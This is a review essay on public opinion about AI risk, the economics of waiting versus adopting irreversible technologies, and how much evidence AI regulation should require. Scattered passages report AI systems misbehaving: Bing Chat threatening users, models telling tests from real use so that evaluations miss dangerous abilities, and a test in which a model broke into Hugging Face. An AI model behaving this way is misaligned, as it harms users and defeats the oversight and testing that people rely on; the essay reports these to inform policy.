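*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 US survey and found more support for slowing or banning advanced AI among people who saw greater risks and among those who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. These correlations do not show that greater trust in government would increase support for regulation, but they suggest that two people who agree about the danger may disagree about a law because only one of them expects the government to handle it well.

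### Opinion in the autumn of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were worried about AI and wanted its development to slow down. In a Quinnipiac University poll in late September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad one (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

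Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the exact percentages depended on the wording and many people chose a neutral answer when they could. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June whether the growing use of AI made people feel more concerned or more excited, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, about twice as many people were more concerned as were more excited.

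Most of this worry predates the extinction warnings of September 2026. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% did in late September. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough to be due to chance. Neither question was about extinction, so these results don't rule out an effect from the warnings. Someone newly afraid of a catastrophe might still expect AI to be useful at work next week.

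The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked what US companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The first answer is the closest in these polls to an evidence threshold, since it makes development depend on a safety evaluation, but the question did not specify how safe a system would have to be or who would judge. By contrast, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people in a CBS News/YouGov poll wanted AI stopped completely. Many people who would accept a temporary halt for testing may reject a permanent one.

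Even widespread concern puts little pressure on a legislature if voters care more about other issues. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries (Trippenbach et al.), respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Legislators may therefore lose few votes by postponing an AI law that most voters support.

### What officials look for

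There is less evidence about officials than about the public. In surveys of local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023, many felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI, but a majority supported government oversight. On the whole, feeling uninformed did not make them want to delay regulation until they knew more.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment that measured whether US state legislators would look for information. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, others gave expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. The researchers counted how many offices clicked links to further material and how many signed up for and attended a webinar. Expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, and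 the two were about equally effective.

These are relative increases, so if 5% of offices had responded to the plain description, about 6.4% would have responded to the expert information and 6.7% to the story. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more, as we would expect if people look for information when they have more to learn. An email about ethics did as well as one about economic competition, regardless of the legislator's party, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

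This experiment is unusual in AI policy research because it measured clicks on a link, which are a real, if small, way of seeking evidence. But the emails did not vary how near or distant the harm was. It is also unclear from the clicks whether an office wanted the information to help write a bill or to justify not writing one yet.

### What a direct test would need

Most of these studies measured worry, policy support or willingness to act. None measured how much evidence people want before they act on an AI risk, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Worry is a poor substitute for that measure, because a legislator worried about high stakes might either ask for another study or vote for a law at once.

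An experiment in which people pay for each piece of evidence would measure this directly, but Menon and Zhang's results suggest that participants might not believe the dates they read. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking participants to act as the regulator of an invented country, for which they would have no earlier forecasts. The instructions would give the date of the harm, its initial probability and the price of each report. After each report, participants would estimate the probability of the harm, then adopt a safeguard, reject it, buy another report or delay the decision without buying one.

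The number of reports participants bought would measure how much evidence they sought, and the probability at which they adopted the safeguard would indicate how much evidence they needed before acting. Postponing without buying a report would count only as delay. Participants would earn less for each report they bought, each safeguard they adopted needlessly and each harm they failed to prevent.

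A study would have to vary the date of the harm and the deadline for the decision separately, to distinguish the effect of distance from the effect of having more time to decide. Testing whether the effect of distance depends on the deadline takes about four times as many participants as testing distance alone, or around 3,100 people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

People might not engage with an invented country as they would with a real risk, and the public may not behave like officials. In a second experiment, researchers could adapt Schiff and Schiff's method by emailing legislative offices a real expert forecast of an AI harm. Half the offices would get a forecast with an early date, and half would get one with a late date. Experts disagree enough that both forecasts could be real. Each email would link separately to a summary of the evidence and a draft bill. If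 the late date led more offices to open the evidence and fewer to open the bill, that would be the first direct sign that distance makes officials want to learn more before they act on AI.

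## When waiting to learn about a risky technology pays

Officials may be right to learn more before acting on AI if they could not undo the action later. Likewise, a company that cannot take back a release may be right to hold it until it knows more. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open. Economists developed the concept for land, investment and climate policy, and since 2023 a few have built it into models of AI. Their results differ on whether AI adoption should be faster or slower, mainly because the models use different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

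### Irreversible choices

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this kind of option value for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. An owner who preserves the land can still build on it later, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. If the owner will learn more about both uses in the meantime, comparing only today's expected benefits makes building now look better than it is.

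Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the missing amount as the difference between two averages. If D and P are the later payoffs from developing and preserving, and E means the expected value, then

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

An owner who learns the payoffs from the two uses, D and P, before picking the better one gets E[max(D, P)] on average. An owner who has to pick without learning anything gets only the larger of the two expected payoffs. The informed owner's average is never lower, even if neither owner dislikes risk.

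Waiting can be the wrong choice even when its option value is positive, because it gives up the benefits of acting now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to clear up confusion on this point. They also distinguished learning through research from learning through development. Research on the medicinal uses of wild plants doesn't require clearing the forest, so it favors waiting. But an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil offshore, which favors some development. They thought that research was usually the better model for environmental harm, and that the right amount of development in other cases depends on how much is needed to learn something useful.

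The costs of a law can be irreversible too. Companies may spend money on equipment or procedures that have no other use, and repealing the law does not return the money. The OECD makes this point about policy costs in general, citing fishing fleets as an investment that is hard to convert to other uses. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to study a hazard, acting first was better if a real hazard had more than a 3.6% chance of striking during the study. That assumed the government could lift the measure afterwards. If the measure is permanent, the threshold rises to 16%, so studying first is better in more cases.

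### "Wait and see" in climate policy

Climate economists have argued about these opposing effects for decades. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that a power company cannot recover what it spends on equipment to clean its emissions, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so there is also a reason to act early. A calculation that leaves out both effects could lead policymakers to act too early or too late.

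In Pindyck's basic model, a government can end emissions at a cost it will never recover, and the future damage from pollution is always uncertain. The government should wait until the damage per unit of pollution reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the ordinary cost-benefit threshold, where γ depends on the discount rate and the trend and volatility of the damage. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait for twice the ordinary threshold. With a volatility of 10%, it should wait for a threshold about 40% above the ordinary one. How long the pollution lasts affects the ordinary threshold but not this factor, because each unit in this model does the same damage however much is already there.

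*Option values and the timing of climate policy* sets out a condition for early action: the option value of protecting the climate plus the cost of catching up after doing too little must exceed the option value of delaying investment plus the cost of adjusting after doing too much. Either sum can be larger.

The prospect of learning may also not change what a government should do now. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, proved that it matters only if today's choice changes the marginal costs or damages (those of doing slightly more) of later choices. In a detailed model of the climate and economy, this link was so weak that the best current policy was the same whether or not the uncertainty would later be resolved. *Learning and climate change* reports a clear consensus in later research that the prospect of learning does not justify postponing emissions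 cuts.

Limiting a risky activity can also produce evidence about the risk. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* argues that even people who doubt that humans cause global warming should want lower emissions, because the climate's response would help show whether they are right. Raising emissions would produce evidence too, but nobody could reverse the increase. A similar test for AI would be to restrict a tutoring system in some schools and compare them with schools that keep using it.

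### A two-period example

The following example shows how the best choice depends on where the evidence comes from and whether adoption is reversible. A society can adopt a technology in one or both of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period. There is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case full use in period two also causes a harm of 10. Use in period one does no harm. Benefits and harm are proportional to the scale of use, and society is risk-neutral and cares equally about both periods. Any evidence is free, arrives between the periods and shows with certainty whether the technology is harmful. If adoption is irreversible, society can expand it in period two but cannot reduce it.

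| Choice in period one | What reveals the truth | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully, irreversibly | Time, use or nothing | 1 + 1 − 0.2 × 10 | 0 |
| Wait | Time | 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |
| Wait | Use only | Society never adopts | 0 |
| Adopt fully, reversibly | Use | 1 + 0.8 × 1 | 1.8 |
| Adopt at one-tenth scale, irreversibly | Use | 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 9 | 0.72 |

Waiting is valuable if society will learn over time whether the technology is safe, because it can then adopt the technology only if it is. If society can learn this only by using the technology, it will know no more in period two than in period one if it waits. Adopting in period two would bring a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 2, so society should never adopt.

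Reversible adoption does best because society earns 1 in period one, learns whether the technology is harmful, and stops if it is. The irreversible pilot earns 0.1 in period one and usually leads to full adoption. But if the technology is harmful, society has to continue at one-tenth scale in period two, with a net loss of 0.9.

Society should hold back at a lower probability of harm if it expects to learn more. If nobody will learn anything, irreversible adoption is worthwhile when that probability is below 20%. If society will learn the truth over time, it should wait when the probability is above 11%. At 5%, it should adopt at once, because that is worth 1.5 and waiting is worth 0.95, even though the option value is still positive, at 0.45.

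These results depend heavily on harm not occurring in period one. If full use of a harmful technology causes a loss of 10 in each period, reversible adoption is worth −0.2, because society gets the evidence by suffering the harm. Waiting for the truth to emerge over time is still worth 0.8. The irreversible pilot is worth 0.52, since it exposes society to only a tenth of the harm in period one. Being able to withdraw a technology is therefore much less useful if it does harm before anyone learns that it is harmful.

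The pilot also has to be informative. If harm occurs only in period two, a pilot at one-tenth scale has positive value only if it would expose a harmful technology at least 56% of the time. Otherwise, finding no harm in the pilot is too weak a sign of safety to justify expanding. If the chance of detection equals the scale of use, a one-tenth pilot has only a 10% chance of exposing the harm. The best irreversible pilot would then be at 78% scale and worth only 0.09. A small trial of an AI model may quickly reveal a common error, but it could easily miss a danger that depends on one malicious user in a million.

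### If time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modeled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may eventually reveal that the new technology has harmful uses. The damage would be proportional to the technology's capability at that point, and some sectors would be unable to switch back. Society learns only from the passage of time, and each year without a disaster makes it more confident that one will not happen.

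A sector should adopt the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη[Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. It multiplies the current probability that a disaster will ever happen (μ), the rate at which it would arrive (λ) and the chance of being unable to switch back (η) by the sum of the lost output from the old technology and the net damage from the new one. The damage per unit of quality is δ, the discount rate is ρ, and gₙ and gₒ are the growth rates of the two technologies.

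Few sectors should switch early on, because μ is high and the new technology is not much better than the old one. As μ falls and the quality gap widens, more should switch, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is therefore gradual and eventually speeds up.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated this with an example in which the probability of disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and each sector using the new technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. In each sector, a disaster would do damage worth one to five times the new technology's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. Their formula implies that no sector should switch for the first 18 years and that half should have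 switched by year 35. By then, the probability of disaster has fallen to about 4%.

If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The first sectors switch earlier, after about nine years, because the new technology soon becomes much better than the old one. But potential damage also grows faster, so the sectors with the most to lose switch later. Faster growth also makes future output count for more relative to present output, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total benefit. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, adoption falls to zero.

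Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation that harms democracy but makes money for social media platforms. A tax equal to the expected damage that companies ignore would correct this, but the government would need to know that damage for each sector. A simpler policy would bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allow it elsewhere.

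Acemoglu and Lensman chose several of the parameter values for illustration and stress that the values are very uncertain, so the dates in this example are not a forecast or a recommended timetable. The model also makes the strong assumption that a disaster arrives at the same rate even if no sector uses the technology, which lets society learn whether it is dangerous without taking any risk. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people may recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. Years without a disaster are also less reassuring if the danger appears only in more capable systems that do not exist yet.

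### If only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that society learns about a technology's harms only by adopting it. In this two-period model, the chance of discovering that a harmful technology is harmful equals the share of society that adopts it in the first period. Harm can occur in both periods, and society would prefer to stop using the technology if it discovered the harm.

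If b is the benefit of full use in each period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and β the weight on the second period, then full, reversible adoption is worthwhile when

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b > 0

The term b − μd is the expected result in the first period. The rest is the benefit of continuing in the second period if the technology turns out to be safe. Adoption can therefore be worthwhile even if society expects to lose in the first period, because using the technology provides evidence about whether it is safe.

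With b = 1, d = 10 and equal weight on both periods, a planner who expects to learn nothing should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 10%. Learning from use raises this limit to 18% if adoption is reversible. If adoption is irreversible, the planner should adopt fully below about 5%, partially between 5% and 12%, and not at all above 12%. At 10%, the best scale is one-half. These figures follow from the payoff function in the 2024 draft, because some of the draft's formulas contain algebra errors.

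Gans also considered "lab learning", in which testing or time can reveal harm without anyone adopting the technology. The table shows whether a planner who expects to learn adopts more or less in the first period than one who expects to learn nothing. An optimist is someone who would adopt without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
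|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster or unchanged for a pessimist |
| Testing or time reveals harm | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

If testing can reveal a technology's harms without adoption, and adoption can be reversed, today's choice doesn't change what people will learn or what they can do later. The prospect of learning then makes no difference to that choice, as in Webster's climate result. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly depends on adoption being irreversible and on evidence arriving whether or not the technology is adopted.

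Gans argues that lab tests work best when a product behaves much the same in the lab as in the world, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when people change their behavior in response to the product. For example, AI might discourage students at first by making assessment harder, but later give them better ways to learn. A short test could miss that later benefit and delay a useful system. It could also miss the harm a new social media algorithm causes slowly.

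Preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it. Gans finds that if better cybersecurity or support for displaced workers would reduce the damage, there is less reason to speed up reversible adoption to gather evidence, because the evidence would help avoid less damage. If adoption is irreversible and evidence comes from testing, the same preparation allows more adoption in the first period.

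The model's main weakness as a guide to catastrophic AI risk is its assumption that society always survives the first period and can use what it learned. Speeding up adoption to find out whether a system causes extinction would be a mistake. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, where learning from experience is at least possible.

### If both time and use reveal the harm

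In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back. Both scaling up and waiting may reveal whether the technology is good or bad. Evidence from one can also change how the company should interpret evidence from the other, as when a side effect of wide use takes years to appear.

The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may ignore some of the harm to others or gain disproportionately from success. The regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for the policy with the best worst-case result. They proved that the regulator can achieve this by capping how far the company may scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. They call this policy an adaptive speed limit.

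The cap for each period is how far the regulator would scale up the technology if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The company may go more slowly but not faster. This works because the company is more eager to expand than society is. If it stays below the cap, it probably knows something unfavorable that makes holding back better for society too. The regulator can therefore benefit from the company's private knowledge without having to learn it.

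In the two-period example, suppose that a pilot at one-tenth of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and that the company bears only a tenth of any harm. Immediate, irreversible adoption is worth 1.8 to the company and a pilot is worth 0.9, so the company adopts fully. For society, full adoption is worth 0 and a pilot is worth 0.72. A speed limit would cap use at one-tenth in period one and remove the cap in period two only if the pilot found no harm.

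Koh and Sanguanmoo also proved that, if there are finitely many possible levels of technology, this speed limit is the only policy that has the best worst-case guarantee and that the regulator would still want to keep later, given what it knew by then. This matters because a company that expects a rule to change may rush or hold back to influence the new one.

A policy with the best worst-case result may do worse on average than another policy. The model also assumes that the regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would monitor them. An AI regulator would have to choose whether to cap computing power, the number of users or what models can do, and each choice could lead to a very different limit.

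The speed limit does not by itself justify a particular pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter seeking a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 was premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

Slower scaling can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for example through safety research, even if this is harder at larger scales. Gan examines when to schedule a fixed-length pause for such research. Pausing later is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and some knowledge from an earlier pause would become outdated. Even then, waiting leaves people less protected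 in the meantime and may make the pause more dangerous. In Gan's main scenario, research is equally productive at every stage and knowledge does not go out of date, so it is best to pause and learn first.

### Companies that pilot early and commit late

A company may have commercial reasons to delay a full commitment to AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait to see how good the next AI models are. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and the paper's model includes only the company's own costs and earnings.

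A company cannot recover the cost of full deployment, and a system built around today's models may benefit only partly from later improvements. A pilot costs less and lets the company learn how to use AI, but it earns nothing while it runs. It is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are expected to be worth more than it costs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that earnings in each period equal the company's skill multiplied by the quality of the AI. Both are 1 today, and deployment costs 1.5. The next models' quality is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Deploying now raises the company's skill by 0.2 but gives it only a fifth of any improvement in quality. A pilot costs 0.2 and raises skill by 0.5. With faster progress, the next models' quality is 2 or 4 instead.

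| Choice now | Expected value | Expected value with faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| Wait | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Pilot | 1.30 | 2.80 |

If no pilot is possible, the company should deploy now in the original case but wait if progress is faster. Faster progress makes all three choices more valuable, but deploying now gains least because the installed system misses most of the improvement. A system that is easy to upgrade would reduce or remove this reason to wait. Greater uncertainty about the next models also makes waiting and piloting more attractive, since the company can still decline to deploy if they turn out to be poor.

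Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can slow adoption, but for a different reason. In their model, greater capabilities do more damage to society if something goes wrong, whereas in Tewari's the harm falls only on early adopters, who are left with an outdated system. A company that follows Tewari's advice might therefore learn from a pilot how to organize its data and train its staff without learning whether the AI is dangerous. The pilot in the two-period example was valuable to society only because it revealed harm.

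### Applying the models to current AI

The models give different advice because they make different assumptions about how evidence arrives, whether adoption is reversible and who bears the harm. None of them estimates all three factors from data on AI, and these factors vary with the AI risk and how an AI model is released.

Evidence about current AI comes from both testing and use. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so some dangers can appear before a release. But that test harmed another company, unlike the harmless laboratory tests in Gans's model. Anthropic discovered attempts to use its models for potentially dangerous biological research because people were already using them. Some effects on education or work may become visible only after years of wide use. A single pace for all AI would therefore be hard to justify by learning alone. The case for delay is stronger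 when further testing could reveal the danger, and the case for a limited release is stronger when only use could reveal it.

**Whether adoption is reversible.** An AI model that a company runs on its own computers is closer to Gans's reversible adoption, because the company can withdraw it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so it fits the irreversible scaling that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe. Even when a company can withdraw a model, the effects of adoption may be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning. Businesses that have rebuilt their work around AI could also find it expensive to stop using it. And withdrawing a model does not undo a cyberattack or fraud that has already happened.

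Victims of fraud and cyberattacks are often not customers of the company whose AI model was involved, so the company may lose much less than they do. The size of this gap depends on the law, customers' reactions and the type of harm, and the gap is an assumption in the formal models. In the two-period example, the company would prefer an irreversible pilot to an irreversible full release only if it bore more than 60% of the harm. A company that releases an AI model quickly may therefore have judged its own losses and gains correctly, even if society would benefit from a slower release.

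## How much proof AI regulation should require

A government may have good reason to slow AI companies down when they bear only part of the harm their models could do. Some people want solid proof of danger before a legislature restricts a new technology, while others think this demand would leave some of the worst risks unregulated. Both sides are writing about AI itself, so their arguments do not depend on generalizing from card games or vaccines. But most of the material is argument, and none of it tests whether people ask for more proof because a harm feels distant.

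### Why evidence about AI arrives late

Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, arises because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. They also trace it to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing things about their systems that outsiders do not.

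Tests before release cannot yet reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Checking whether a model can help make a weapon may also mean asking it to help make one.

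Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models performed in internal tests. They often keep this private, sometimes for good reasons such as security, and sometimes to hide the use of unlicensed data. The leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they sell. Outside scientists can't easily check a company's results by building a similar model, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

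Even good evidence may not lead to action. A company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into practice.

In the earlier two-period example, waiting helped only if it would later become clear whether the technology was harmful. If developers hold the evidence and do not have to share it, a legislature can wait for years and learn little.

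### The case for a high threshold

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of large AI models, and the companies supplying their computing power, adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee the models. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system.

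These objections are mainly about the remedy. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In effect, he argued that the bill would prevent less harm than its supporters thought (a lower H) and hold back useful innovation (a higher C). Either would raise the action threshold, C / (C + H), whatever the probability of a catastrophe.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, denied that it lacked an empirical basis. In a statement published by California Senate District 11, he complained that Newsom had called the risks urgent and also asked for caution. But the two positions are compatible if the evidence that a risk exists is stronger than the evidence that a particular law would reduce it.

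Other opponents doubted the risk itself. Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, and that the bill could weaken US competitiveness. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote this letter and similar statements but disagree with them.

One of those statements comes from Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants lawmakers to keep the existing rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a weapon with a search engine and textbooks, and a 3 in 1,000 chance with the help of an AI model. The marginal risk is 2 in 1,000, which is the right figure for estimating how much harm a restriction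 on the model could prevent.

A model's marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies include existing AI models in the comparison. If ten successive models each add 2 in 1,000 to the attacker's chance of success, it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 21 in 1,000, although no single model looks much worse than the last. Casper and colleagues add that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculative. A legislature that insists on knowing the marginal risk may therefore have to wait until a system is already in use.

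In *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from AGI is meaningless because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. They reject the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof. They think policymakers should avoid firm commitments based on speculation.

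Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are poor. Experts' figures differ by a factor of hundreds, and months of debate have barely changed them. But leaving AI unregulated is also a choice, and it is the best one only if the probability is below the threshold for acting, so a government that refuses to estimate the probability is still relying on a view about it. The poor estimates are a more persuasive reason to prefer measures that make sense whether the probability is high or low than a reason not to regulate.

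Early rules can also go out of date. Several laws and bills apply to models based on how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, which may make training thresholds less effective. A legislature that had built a strict law around such a threshold might need years to amend it.

Many supporters of a high threshold want it only for some kinds of rules. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers asked for a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal" measures. This agrees with the economics of option value, in which a government has more reason to learn before taking a step that is hard to undo.

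People also demand strong proof of present harms. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford University center, said there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination, which is a present harm if it occurs at all. So distance can't be the only reason people demand strong proof.

### Why the available evidence may mislead

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the evidence now available makes some risks look smaller than they are, so governments that require a high standard of evidence before regulating will consistently neglect those risks.

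Part of the problem is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft introduced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on the decisions that led to it.

Selective disclosure can mislead a government even if every published result is accurate. In the earlier example, a government thought a hazard had a 10% chance of being real. A reassuring result from a study that is right 80% of the time lowered this to 2.7%, which is below the action threshold of 4.8%. Suppose instead that a company runs three independent studies of this quality and publishes only a reassuring one. If the hazard is real, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three will be reassuring. The probability should therefore fall only to 5.2%, which is above the threshold, so the government should act. If it does not know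 about the other two studies, it will lower its estimate to 2.7% and wrongly do nothing.

Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly harmful statements about a group of people, but the model may still show subtler biases in the words and ideas it associates with that group. Standard tests do not always help. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests meant to measure AI systems' safety mostly reflected their general capabilities.

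A kind of disaster that has never happened has no record to study. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that these successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if every flight had a 10% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed 39% of the time.

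The companies that AI laws would affect pay for much of the research and carry out some of it themselves. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had received money from big technology companies or worked for them. They also report that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not disclose that five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies. The article was later updated with a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with those the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation.

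These biases make a lack of evidence less reassuring, but we can't infer the size of a risk from them. Bias can also exaggerate a risk, for example when a frightening test result gets more attention than a dull one. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. If a government learns that its evidence is skewed, it should rely less on that evidence and stay closer to its initial estimate of the risk. That estimate would still be a reason to act if it was 10%, or a reason not to act if it was 0.1%.

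### Rules that produce information

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a labeling rule, because the rule will supply some of the missing evidence.

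Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures of this kind. Governments could, for example, make developers register their most advanced models, assess the risks, get an independent assessment, and report serious incidents. Legislators could agree on these measures without agreeing on which AI risks are real. By their count in February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

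The worked example shows why such rules need less proof. As before, society loses 1 from a needless restriction and 20 from a missed hazard. The last column gives the value of a study that is right 80% of the time.

| Chance that the hazard is real | Restrict now, without a study? | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 0 |
| 2% | No | 0.12 |
| 4% | No | 0.45 |
| 10% | Yes | 0.32 |
| 20% | Yes | 0 |

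At 2%, the government should not restrict the technology. But it should adopt a reporting rule that gives equally good evidence if the rule costs less than 0.12, about an eighth of the cost of a needless restriction. At 1%, no result from a study of this quality would change the decision, so even a cheap rule is not worthwhile for this hazard alone. Information rules therefore require some reason for concern, but less than restrictions do. A real reporting rule would also cover many hazards, which makes it easier to justify.

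Reporting rules may also change how companies behave. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of a product, because the documents could be used against them in court. If every developer has to document its precautions, courts and the public can compare them, which gives developers a reason to keep up with the most careful ones. The rules can therefore burden a company with legal risk and pressure to take more precautions, in addition to paperwork.

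Critics say that 15 new requirements would be a heavy burden, and that reporting rules would lead to restrictions later. Casper and colleagues reply that the major developers have already promised to do much of this, and that later restrictions would pass only if lawmakers found the evidence persuasive. The reply about existing promises is convincing for registration but less so for independent assessments, which take time and require access to the model. If a developer may not release a model until the assessor has finished, the rule also restricts what the developer can do, in addition to producing information.

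Many people who want a high threshold for restrictions also want governments to help produce evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that it did not say what regulators should do about them. By July 2025, many of the same researchers had more specific proposals. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make major companies disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who risk a ban or a lawsuit when they test a model's safeguards by trying to get around them. The two camps still disagree about how much proof a restriction needs.

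### California's second attempt

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts. In June 2025 they recommended starting with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. California turned this advice into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

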